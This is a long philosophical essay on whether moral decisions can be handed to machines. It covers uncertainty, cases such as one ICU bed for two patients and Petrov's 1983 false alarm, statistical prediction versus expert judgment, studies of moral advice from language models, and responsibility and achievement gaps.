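The economist Frank Knight gave "uncertainty" its technical meaning in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). In his terms, people face risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and uncertainty when they don't. A gambler can work out from the shape of a fair die that a six has one chance in six. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a warehouse fire this way, but can estimate it by counting how many similar warehouses have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble his. He has to form an estimate, Knight wrote, and then estimate how far to trust it. Knight thought that most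 human conduct rests on estimates like this.

He also conceded two points that count against the rival view. He thought the distinction makes no practical difference in a single case, because the person turns his opinion into rough odds and treats them like any others. He also accepted that uncertainty tends to shrink when somebody groups cases together, even fairly dissimilar ones. The official may have no idea how often a temporary job lasts the winter, but an office with records on nine thousand debtors can count how many did. Some of the uncertainty in the hardship case therefore exists only because she hasn't seen the office's records, and it would be odd if her merit depended on that.

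A person can know all the facts and still not know what is right, for instance when weighing the interests of animals against those of people. The nine thousand files don't remove this uncertainty, and more files wouldn't either, because they record what officials decided, not whether they were right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) say that economists and philosophers have studied uncertainty about facts at length but neglected uncertainty about what is right, and argue that it has norms of its own.

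A choice can also be hard for someone who is uncertain about nothing. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) compares a lemon sorbet with a slice of apple pie. You taste both and find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't prefer it to the sorbet. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the improved pie would be tastier than the sorbet, so they weren't equal. You aren't missing information, since nobody knows better than you what tastes good to you. Chang concludes that the two desserts are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

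### One bed and two patients

A hospital has one free bed in intensive care and two patients who need it. Clara's chance of survival is 0.3 without the bed and 0.8 with it. Tom's is 0.6 without it and 0.9 with it. The bed raises Clara's chance by 0.5 and Tom's by 0.3.

If the doctor wants as many people as possible to survive, he can calculate who should get the bed. Giving it to Clara leads to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 expected survivors, and giving it to Tom leads to 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. The difference of 0.2 is Clara's gain from the bed, 0.5, minus Tom's, 0.3. Across a hundred such pairs, choosing the patient who gains more would save about twenty more lives than choosing the other. This is a decision under risk, and a pocket calculator can make it once the doctor has accepted the aim.

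Somebody still has to accept the aim. A doctor might think that Tom should have some chance of the bed, and hold a lottery in which Clara has five tickets and Tom three. The expected gain is 5/8 × 0.5 + 3/8 × 0.3 = 0.425 lives, instead of the 0.5 expected from giving Clara the bed. Probability can't settle whether fairness is worth 0.075 of a life. Somebody also has to choose which facts to use, since the doctor could include any fact about the patients in the calculation. Lekka-Kowalik describes a similar case with one respirator and asks whether it matters that one patient is a child and the other an adult, or that one is a famous writer and the other has Down's syndrome.

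Now remove the probabilities. The disease is new, and all the doctor can say is that the bed would raise Clara's chance by somewhere between 0.1 and 0.7, and Tom's by somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and they disagree:

- A cautious rule compares the worst results. Tom gains at least 0.2 and Clara may gain only 0.1, so Tom gets the bed.
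- A rule that splits the difference compares the midpoints, 0.4 for Clara and 0.3 for Tom, so Clara gets it.
- A rule that minimises regret asks how badly each choice could turn out compared with the other. Choosing Clara could waste at most 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and choosing Tom could waste 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so again Clara gets it.

A machine can follow any of these rules. But choosing between them takes an attitude to danger, and the ranges don't supply one.

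The doctor could instead know the probabilities but be unsure what matters. Clara is old, with a 0.5 chance of survival, and would live about six more years if she survived. Tom is young, with a 0.3 chance, and would live about fifty. Counting lives favours Clara by 0.2 expected lives. Counting years favours Tom by 12 expected years, because 0.3 × 50 = 15 and 0.5 × 6 = 3. If the doctor is 60 per cent confident that lives are what counts and 40 per cent confident that years are, he can't simply weight the two results by his confidence and add them, because one is in lives and the other in years. He needs an exchange rate, which neither view specifies. If he treats a life as worth 40 years, the two sides balance exactly (0.6 × 0.2 × 40 = 4.8, and 0.4 × 12 = 4.8). He should choose Clara if he values a life at more than 40 years, and Tom if he values it at less.

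Finally, suppose that both patients will live whoever gets the bed, and the doctor knows every consequence. The bed would either save Clara's sight or spare Tom ten years of severe pain. The doctor can't say that either benefit is greater. He still couldn't if the bed would also spare Clara a week of nausea, so he doesn't think the two original benefits are equal.

A program that gives each option a single score cannot represent what he thinks. It would have to give Tom's benefit the same score as Clara's benefit alone and as Clara's benefit plus the relief from nausea. Those last two would then have the same score, although the second is plainly better. A programmer could avoid this by using several scales and having the program report "no ranking" when they disagree, but the program would need a further instruction about what to do in those cases.

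Chang thinks people can still choose when their reasons run out. Someone torn between philosophy and law can commit herself to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so create a reason for herself that she didn't have before. She can also drift into law because it is the safest path ("Law schools are populated with drifters"), which Chang doesn't think is irrational either. Whichever she does makes her into one kind of agent or another.

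This comes close to supporting the rival view, but it applies much better to choosing a career than to allocating a hospital bed. Tom could fairly ask why his ten years of pain should depend on what sort of doctor his doctor has chosen to become. Chang thinks it would be irrational to choose a career by tossing a coin, but tossing one between Clara and Tom would at least treat them alike, and a machine can do that. So when calculation can't settle the choice, it isn't clear that a personal commitment is the best way to decide. The doctor's judgment seems more valuable earlier, in noticing which facts matter and recognising that calculation can't settle the case. He will also have to explain his decision to the patient who doesn't get the bed.

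### Whether rules can ever be enough

Kant pointed out in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that even good rules are not enough, because a person applying a rule has to see that the case falls under it. She could use a second rule to decide this, but then she would have to apply that rule too, and so on without end. At some point she must recognise the case without a rule. Kant called this ability judgment and thought that people could practise it but not be taught it. A doctor or a judge might know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Even the pension case needs a little judgment, since the official has to recognise a creased, coffee-stained certificate as one of the right papers.

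The fact that a machine has only rules doesn't show that it can't judge. If applying each rule required another rule, a machine couldn't do anything, yet pension programs work. A processor doesn't look up a rule for following its instructions, because engineers have built it so that one state leads to the next. The regress ends in circuits for the machine and in a trained ability for the official. Kant also thought that examples sharpen judgment, and called them its go-cart, the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk. A program trained on old hardship files learns from examples too, so Kant's argument is no objection to training one.

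McDowell (1979) argued in *Virtue and Reason* that no set of rules can capture what a good person knows. However thoughtfully a good person wrote the rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even if she had not changed her mind. McDowell compared virtue to perception, since a kind person reliably sees what a situation requires.

McDowell argued that a kind person can behave reliably without following a formula, even an unstated one. He used an example from Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1,000, 1,004 and insists that he is going on in the same way. No further formula is certain to correct him, since he could misread that one too. Most people continue the series correctly because they share a training and a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. McDowell thought that if even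 arithmetic depends on this, demanding a formula in ethics is mere prejudice.

Hard cases provide another argument. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a lecture handout on McDowell, describes a disagreement in which both people have run out of arguments and one can only say "You just don't see it." According to the handout, if morality were a code, one of them would just be failing to work out what the code implies, and the case wouldn't really be hard. This isn't convincing, because working out what a code implies can itself be hard, as it was to prove Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of mathematics.

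Jonathan Dancy argues that morality doesn't depend on principles at all, because whether a fact counts as a reason depends on the circumstances. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you learn that he stole it from a library, having borrowed it from him no longer gives you a reason to return it to him. A critic can amend the principle to "return what you borrow unless the lender stole it", but Dancy will expect endless further exceptions.

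The most damaging reply is probably from Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. Children learn to use words like "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases in much the same way as everyone else. So there must be some pattern for them to pick up, however complicated. Trained programs can pick up patterns that nobody can state. If McDowell and Dancy are right, the office can't replace its officials with a list of written conditions, but their arguments are much weaker against replacing them with a program that has learned from the officials' own decisions.

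Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked in both philosophy and computer science, argued that such a program would still lack judgment. His 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* defines judgment as dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action, and contrasts it with reckoning, the calculation computers excel at. Someone who judges can tell the world from her description of it, and cares when they don't match.

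Suppose the woman's file contains the entry "son: ill", and the official hears from a neighbour that the boy died last week. The official will start her assessment again, because it was about the boy. A program that has only the file will keep using the entry until somebody corrects it. An engineer could connect the program to the register of deaths, though Smith would presumably say that this only gives it another entry. He didn't claim that no machine could ever judge. Some programs can now check records and flag contradictions that nobody asked them to look for, so the difference between the program and the official is harder to see from outside than it was in 2019, and is now mostly a question of whether the program cares about the boy.

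### Weizenbaum and Moor

Joseph Weizenbaum thought that people should keep certain decisions from computers even if the computers got them right. In the passage from his 1976 book that Moor quotes, he admits that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, in the sense that they can flip coins in very sophisticated ways. They may sometimes even be correct. But they would always reach their verdicts on bases that "no human being should be willing to accept", because a computer is an outsider to human life. Merely to ask what a judge knows that nobody could tell a computer struck him as obscene. (Pope Francis drew a contrast like Weizenbaum's between deciding and choosing in 2024, but used the two words the other way round.)

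In a 1979 paper, Moor argued that how well a computer can do an intellectual task is an empirical question, to be settled by gathering evidence, and that for most such tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would catch up with human beings. He criticised enthusiasts for the same reason. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would soon handle every problem the human mind could, and Moor saw no strong evidence for this.

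He had in mind two kinds of evidence, the record of decisions and the reasons given for them. Which matters more depends on how clear the standards are. Betting on horses has clear standards because a horse either wins or doesn't, so a woman who picks winners all season doesn't need to explain how. The standards for grading essays are fuzzy, and nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so a student who wants to check them has to look at the professor's reasons.

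Moor's example of a machine working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules and could show the doctor which ones led to its recommendation. In a preliminary test, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases, and they didn't always agree about the right treatment.

He replied to Weizenbaum that an outsider who lacks information may still be competent. A visiting doctor can treat people whose customs she doesn't share, and a computer may be good at treating infections even though it will never have one. He also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If Weizenbaum meant a computer's internal workings, we seldom know those of another person either. If he meant its reasons, a computer might conceivably produce a better theory of justice than any judge has.

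Moor's reply misses a sound point in Weizenbaum's view, that a correct verdict isn't always enough. A parole board that reached the right verdict by reading tea leaves would still wrong the prisoner, who is owed attention to his case. But tea leaves have no connection with his fitness for release, and a program could respond to his record and conduct instead. Weizenbaum didn't show that the bases for a program's decisions must always be as bad as tea leaves.

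Moor thought computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them take priority. This was the only limit on delegation he endorsed, and he thought it would exclude very little, since people rarely change their basic values. He rejected a ban on computers making decisions that people want to make for themselves, because he thought lives saved could outweigh the pleasure of deciding. He also rejected a ban on computers making decisions that people make better, because he would accept slightly worse decisions if they spared people dull or dangerous work.

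Moor's limit may keep more decisions from machines than he expected. When the doctor had to decide whether lives or years should count, he was setting a priority between basic values in the course of an ordinary working day. A hospital could set that priority once and let the machine apply it, and perhaps Moor would have recommended this. But the machine would then face a choice between Clara's sight and Tom's pain, which nobody had ranked. If Moor's limit covers every such case, people must keep many hard decisions, and his position is closer to Weizenbaum's than either man would have liked.

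Moor also warned against accepting a decision because "the computer says so". A company might announce that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer had only listed the most recently hired fifth. He added that the matter was most serious in an age when computers had some part in decisions about launching missiles.

### Petrov's decision

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight an alarm went off. The screens indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The warning had the highest reliability rating. Relations between the two countries were very poor. Earlier that month, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

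Petrov's job was to report a launch to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He telephoned them but said it was a false alarm, then waited to find out whether he was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

Petrov had some reasons for his decision. He had learned that a real American attack would involve a great many missiles, and it made little sense to start a nuclear war with five. The satellite system was new and he didn't entirely trust it. The staff who watched the satellite images couldn't see any missiles. None of this proved the alarm was false, and the ground radars couldn't yet have confirmed or refuted it. Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even.

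Petrov's reasoning had the form of a calculation, but he had no figures to put into it. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, that one attack in twenty would begin with only five missiles, and that the satellites would produce a false alarm like this on one night in a thousand. The false alarm is then 2,000 times as likely as the attack. Now suppose that the chance of an attack on a given night in such a tense month was one in a hundred, and that false alarms happened on one night in ten thousand. The attack is then five times as likely as the false alarm. Petrov faced uncertainty in Knight's sense, because he had no way of knowing which set of invented numbers was closer to the truth. Nobody had ever started a nuclear war this way, and the satellite system had hardly any history.

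People sometimes praise Stanislav Petrov for saving the world, which may overstate what he did. The Russian government has said that its leaders would never have launched missiles on the basis of a single warning system. But the case for praising him doesn't really depend on whether he prevented a war. The warning system had already reported an attack, and he could have followed procedure, which would have protected him, by passing the report on and leaving the consequences to other people. Instead he asked whether the report was true, with millions of lives in mind, and accepted the blame that would follow if he was wrong. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log.

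Petrov's decision strongly supports the rival view, though it doesn't prove everything its defenders want it to. An engineer could have programmed the system to discount an attack of only five missiles. The alarm would then have stayed silent, Petrov would have earned no praise, and nobody would have regretted it. It would be deeply wrong to leave faults in an early-warning system so that officers could show good judgment. The merit of Petrov's decision is a reason to admire him and to keep people like him on duty while the machines are unreliable, but it doesn't justify preserving the uncertainty.

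The case also doesn't show that people in general judge better than machines. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he thought that some of his colleagues, who had trained as soldiers, might have passed the alarm on. The police officers in Vienna who fined the old woman over her dog would probably have passed it on.

### Whether uncertainty adds only luck

If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have delayed his country's response to a nuclear attack, and historians would have written about him very differently, even though his evidence and reasons would have been the same. One objection this suggests to the rival view is that uncertainty adds luck to a decision, not merit.

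Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams raised the general problem in a pair of papers in 1976. If two drivers are equally careless, and one gets home safely while the other kills a child who has run into the road, people blame the second driver far more, though the only difference was where the child happened to be. Nagel called such cases moral luck. He also found moral luck in the situations that test people and the temperament they bring to them, since people choose neither. Somebody who behaved shamefully under a dictatorship might have led a harmless life if his firm had sent him abroad a few years earlier.

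Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who deserts his family to paint in the tropics. Whether he can justify this to himself depends on whether he becomes a great painter, which he can't know when he leaves. Williams thought success might give him a justification, though not one his family would have to accept.

A defender of the rival view can answer that merit depends on how well a person decides given what she knows. Petrov would then deserve the same praise however things had turned out, and the two careless drivers would deserve the same blame. This is a good answer to the problem of luck in results, but a weaker one to the problem of luck in circumstances. A colleague with Petrov's good sense who was asleep at home that night had no chance to earn any merit. Perhaps the colleague is just as good a person, and Petrov has done more that deserves praise.

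But if merit depends on the quality of the decision, as this answer implies, uncertainty isn't what earns it. A doctor who knows nothing about Clara's and Tom's chances and chooses Tom because he is nearer the door has decided under great uncertainty but deserves no credit. People deciding under uncertainty can show care, and sometimes courage, by finding out what they can and admitting what they can't. They can also show care when the facts are certain, as the official did when she spent her lunch breaks looking for the missing pension contributions. So the first step of the rival view should be only that good judgment under uncertainty is one way to earn merit.

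### Statistical rules against experts

Another objection is that people aren't very good at the judgment the rival view praises them for. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules at predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole or a student would fail. The rules did at least as well as the experts in almost every study.

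Later research has mostly supported him. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were on average about 10 per cent more accurate than experts. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the experts in only 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did no better relative to the mechanical methods, and experts did comparatively worse when they had interviewed the person.

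Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used test scores to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic, and built a simple formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas usually diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinicians they imitated. A formula weighs the same score the same way every time, while a clinician may weigh it differently when tired or after seeing a memorable patient. For the same reason, a hardship program trained on an official's old files might apply her standards more steadily than she does.

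Meehl himself gave the standard reply. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does. If he broke his leg on Thursday, anybody who knows that should ignore the formula. Petrov's thought about the five missiles gave him a similar reason to disregard the warning. But experts tend to see too many such exceptions, and when they overrule a good formula freely, they usually make its predictions worse.

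Research on newer systems also casts doubt on combining human and machine judgment. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. When the people alone were better than the system alone, the combination outperformed both.

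None of this research can test judgments of hardship, because it all needs a correct answer to compare the predictions with, such as whether a prisoner broke parole. Such decisions have what Moor called clear standards. Later events may show whether the woman's job lasted the winter, but they won't show whether the official was right to call her situation hardship. The studies give the official a strong reason to consult a formula about the job, but they can't establish how much the job should matter.

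The doctor with one bed should therefore probably let a well-tested formula supply the figures of 0.5 and 0.3, and distrust his own feeling that Tom looks like a fighter. He need not lose any merit by doing so. A doctor who overrules a better method because he enjoys relying on his instincts treats his patients no better than the one who stayed up with the old journals while the program sat on his desk. He still has to judge what to do with the figures, and whether something about this patient that the formula doesn't take into account makes its prediction wrong.

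### Moral advice from language models

Two studies published by Danica Dillion and colleagues in 2025 make it harder for a defender of the rival view to say that machines might predict better than people but have nothing to offer on moral questions. In the first, 501 Americans rated moral explanations written by an OpenAI language model above those written by other Americans. In the second, 900 people compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on dilemmas that readers had sent to The Ethicist, his *New York Times* column. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

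An experiment by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues in 2024 had found something similar. They gave 299 American adults pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong, without mentioning that GPT-4 had written one of each pair. The participants rated the model's passages higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous the author seemed. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written half of the passages, the participants could usually tell which ones, possibly because the model's passages were better.

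These results are difficult to reconcile with Weizenbaum's view, since ordinary people seem quite willing to accept a computer's reasons. But they don't show that the advice was right. The raters were judging answers to other people's problems and never had to live with the results. Appiah writes for newspaper readers who expect some personality, and strangers might rate him as less thoughtful because of it. People can also be poor judges of the advice they get. When Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, their opinions shifted toward whatever it recommended, yet most said they would have thought the same without it. The researchers had easily obtained advice on both sides because ChatGPT's answer changed from one occasion to the next.

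Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found another kind of inconsistency in 2025. Several language models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, so rewording a dilemma could reverse their advice. People showed this tendency much less. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all these experiments, and the inconsistencies may well have shrunk.

A more lasting difficulty is that Moor wanted people to check a computer's competence under fuzzy standards by looking at its reasons. That worked for MYCIN because the rules it displayed were the ones that had produced its recommendation. A language model can write an excellent argument for a waiver and an equally good one against it, and neither need describe what led to its verdict. As these systems get better at giving reasons, those reasons become weaker evidence of competence. Moor's other kind of evidence, the computer's record, isn't available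 when nobody can say which past verdicts were correct. Human experts can also invent justifications afterwards, but people have had more time to learn which of their colleagues do so.

Even excellent advice supplies only the first of Lekka-Kowalik's two judgments, that something should be done. Suppose the official, with the woman's permission, gives the hardship file to a language model and gets a recommendation to grant a waiver. The official notices that the recommendation assumes the son lives at home, confirms this with the woman by phone, and signs. She deserves credit much as Ava did for consulting her rabbi about the weapon. If Owen pastes in the same file and signs whatever comes back because he is in a hurry, nobody in the office has made a judgment about the woman, even though she gets the same waiver.

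## Responsibility after a decision is handed over

When Owen signs whatever the language model recommends, the woman still gets her waiver, and it is hard to identify anyone who has lost anything. Step 4 of the argument from necessity generalises from cases like this to the claim that if a choice earns neither praise nor blame, people can hand it to a machine without moral loss.

Very few choices meet that condition. Even in the pension case, the official can earn blame. If a program refuses the man his pension by mistake, he is just as poor as if she had made the mistake herself, but there may be nobody he can fairly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

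### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the original version of the argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator or the manufacturer usually has that control.
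3. When a machine learns while it works, neither of them can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

Matthias explains the second premise with the example of a candle. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects to have to manage an explosion. With a more complicated machine, the operator learns from the manual what it will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for how she uses it.

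For the third premise he describes the lifts in an office tower, which learn from the traffic. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they might wait there when idle, and stop doing so once it ends. Because they learn by trial and error, even a perfect programmer couldn't prevent every mistake. One day a lift strands an executive for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

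Matthias didn't think human supervision could solve the problem. In another of his examples, a program diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where it is useful because no pathologist is there to check it. He also thought most people would refuse to give such machines up.

Many newer programs, including most language models, stop learning before their release, so the third premise doesn't fit them exactly. But Matthias also pointed out that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by inspecting it. That is still largely true, despite a lot of research.

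The weakest part of the argument is the step from prediction to control. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. The manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop. But anyone who sells a robot that experiments with its own movements in family homes can foresee that it might hit a child, and can limit its speed. Dog owners don't know which visitor their dog will bite either, and we still hold them responsible for leaving the gate open. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might likewise be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

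In the cancer example, the programmer deliberately made the system more likely to raise false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. A healthy woman who spends a month believing she is dying because of a false alarm has therefore suffered from the programmer's choice. The programmer can probably defend that choice very well, but can still be asked to do so.

This leaves a smaller gap than Matthias claimed. The gap covers cases where the manufacturer took every sensible precaution, the operator used the machine properly, and the machine caused a kind of harm nobody had reason to expect.

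### Whether anything is missing

Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Sparrow argued that using weapons that can't be responsible for what they do would undermine the principles of just war. In Sparrow's view, a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon chooses its own targets, its programmers can't foresee those choices, the officer who launches it doesn't make them, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

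Sparrow makes a stronger claim than Matthias, because he holds that killing is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. This may be too strict. Artillery shells sometimes land in the wrong place through nobody's fault, and few people think this alone makes artillery impermissible. Sparrow could reply that a stray shell is an accident, whereas an autonomous weapon would be working as intended when it selected its victim.

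Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. As Danaher reports, Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that if a machine can't fittingly be blamed and no person is at fault, then nobody ought to be blamed and nothing is missing. If some person is at fault, we can blame that person. Matthias himself gives an example that supports Tigard's argument. A NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a twenty-minute delay, when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and the public pays for the loss. Most people would call this bad luck and see no moral problem.

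Tigard is right that not every harm needs a culprit. But the man who was refused his pension could once have demanded that a careless official explain herself and apologise. He loses that recourse when the office arranges its work so that no official ever sees a file. Unlike the harm done by a sandstorm, this loss results from a choice the office made.

He has lost more than one thing. Danaher cites a report for the European Commission on driverless vehicles that distinguishes, among other things, having nobody to blame for a harm, nobody to account for it publicly and nobody to pay for it. The office can deal with the last two by making a named official answer complaints and by setting money aside for mistakes. It can't make someone guilty by regulation, and it would be wrong to try.

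Another reply is that people are responsible for the decision to delegate. If so, "the computer says so", which Moor warned against accepting, is no excuse. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci goes further and claims that people who delegate remain fully responsible for the outcome. Danaher illustrates this with hospital managers who have to divide a budget among treatments for different illnesses. If they would have been responsible for a bad allocation they made themselves, it is hard to see why letting a machine make it should excuse them.

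The managers are responsible for choosing the machine, but Di Nucci's stronger claim is doubtful. If they tested it for a year against their own best work, and it did better but then made a terrible mistake about one clinic, they made a good decision that turned out badly. Similarly, somebody who recommends an excellent surgeon isn't to blame when the surgeon turns up drunk for the first time in his career. The managers are responsible for choosing carefully, watching for mistakes and stopping the machine when it makes them, but not for everything it does.

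*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives a formal account of how people can be responsible for a responsibility gap. In their example, factories A and B stand on a river, each with 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and it takes 15 kilograms to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its pollutant, then B decides, knowing what A did. Jiang and Naumov count a factory as responsible for the dead fish only if it could have guaranteed that they lived, whatever happened afterwards.

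Suppose A dumps its pollutant. The fish will die whatever B does, so B isn't responsible. But A isn't responsible either, because if it had held back, B could still have killed them. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the dead fish. Yet A could have prevented the fish from dying with nobody responsible. If A had held back and B had dumped, B would have been responsible, because B could have saved the fish. So A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. A third factory might require another level. Jiang and Naumov prove that if *n* agents each act once, in turn, and the harm happens, at least one of them is responsible at level *n* or below.

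Most people would blame A for the poison, and the gap in this example exists only because the definition requires a guarantee. The definition also relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which Frankfurt attacked. But the idea of second-order responsibility is useful in the benefits office. A minister who approves a pension program and appoints nobody to check its refusals may not be to blame for any particular refusal. She could have appointed a checker, who would have been responsible for missing the mistake, so she is responsible for not appointing one. How much blame she deserves also depends on what she knew, which the theorem doesn't cover.

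### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe a similar problem for good results. They argue that automation threatens achievement, which is a key part of what makes work meaningful. An achievement gap opens when people produce something good with a machine and nobody seems to deserve credit for it.

On their account, an achievement requires a valuable result that the person's own abilities bring about with some effort. Suppose a doctor's program identifies a rare infection from a routine blood test. He reads the result, agrees with it, and prescribes the right antibiotic, and the patient recovers. The result is valuable, but his abilities had very little to do with finding the infection, and reading the screen took him two minutes. The diagnosis isn't much of an achievement for him, though it was a considerable one for a doctor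 in 1985 who stayed up searching the journals to make it. The program's engineers deserve credit for building it, but they knew nothing about this patient.

The doctor may have achieved other things that day, such as noticing that the patient looked worse and ordering the test, or talking a frightened man into taking the drug. So even if automation removes some achievements, there may not be fewer overall. Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation may undermine people's achievements at work but argues that the further claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. His argument about blame suggests a similar argument about credit, that none is missing if nobody earned any for the diagnosis.

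Danaher and Nyholm's account of the achievement gap conflicts with the argument from necessity. They think that people had something valuable and lost it by delegating, while the argument implies that it was never there. A defender of the argument might still welcome the gap, since it seems to confirm that machines and credit don't go together.

The loss may not be a moral one, since a brilliant diagnosis mostly earns credit for skill. A doctor who uses the program because he wants his patient treated quickly can deserve as much moral praise as before. Having fewer chances to make brilliant diagnoses may make medicine duller, which matters to doctors, but it is a poor reason to delay a patient's treatment.

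### Credit and blame for using generative AI

A doctor who follows a machine's correct diagnosis gets little credit, but he gets plenty of blame if he follows a wrong one without looking at the patient. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that this pattern holds generally for people who use generative AI (programs that produce content such as text and images). A person can deserve blame for a bad result merely by being reckless or negligent, while credit for a good one requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. The program reduces what he has to put in, which makes credit harder to earn, but it does not excuse carelessness.

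Even before AI, people who handed over a task could get little credit for the result but much of the blame if it went wrong. A man who brings a shop-bought cake to a party gets very little credit for it, but a great deal of blame if he didn't check it for nuts and another guest is allergic. Generative AI extends this asymmetry to far more work.

This counts against step 4. Someone who delegates a choice that earns no praise can still be blamed for delegating it carelessly.

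In a study published in 2024, members of the same group later tested part of the claim on people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave people more credit for good output if they had used a personalised language model rather than a standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful output, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. This fits the idea that credit depends on how much of the result comes from the user, while blame mostly doesn't. British participants also blamed people who had used any language model more than people who had used none. The original claim predicted that the standard for blame would stay the same, but using AI may increase the blame some people receive when things go wrong.

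### Danaher on tragic choices

All of these arguments assume that it is bad when nobody is responsible. Danaher argues that it is sometimes good. He is concerned with tragic choices, in which a person has two moral obligations, can't satisfy both, and is still bound by the one she sacrifices. The doctor who must use one bed either to save Clara's sight or to spare Tom ten years of pain faces such a choice.

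Danaher takes the idea partly from Bernard Williams, who compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. A man who thinks he was married on a Friday drops that belief completely when he learns that the date on his certificate was a Saturday. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at a university in New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still think about New York while he is on the beach. Williams thought moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire. The doctor who gives Clara the bed still feels she owed something to Tom.

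Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. If "ought" implies "can", the doctor has no duty to help both patients, because she can't. Others think that a careful enough comparison of the consequences will nearly always show which duty matters more. Danaher sides with Williams, but says his argument doesn't depend on Williams being right. As long as reasonable people can't be sure which value should take priority, they will still have the burden of wondering whether they chose rightly.

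He describes three ways of coping with it:

- People can fall back on illusion and persuade themselves that there was no real conflict. This is comfortable and helps them to act, but it rewards ignorance and may collapse when someone points out what they ignored.
- They can delegate. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can ask an arbitrator. But delegation may only move the burden, as when social media companies hire moderators to look at horrifying material so that nobody else has to.
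- They can take responsibility, which develops their moral character. It also leads to guilt and harsh blame, often for choices that had no good answer.

Machines make delegation more attractive because, as far as anyone knows, a program won't be distressed by having to decide about Tom, so the doctor can hand over the decision without passing the burden to someone else. But Danaher thinks this works only if we don't then trace responsibility back to her. If everyone blames her for the program's choice, she might as well have made it herself. So he thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps.

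Step 4 of the argument from necessity supports delegating decisions because they carry no moral weight, whereas Danaher would delegate some of the heaviest decisions people face. He concedes that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral choices, and that dishonest companies will call a choice tragic to escape blame for it. He therefore wants an open discussion before anyone delegates such a choice, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm. He also accepts that choosing between delegation and responsibility may itself be tragic.

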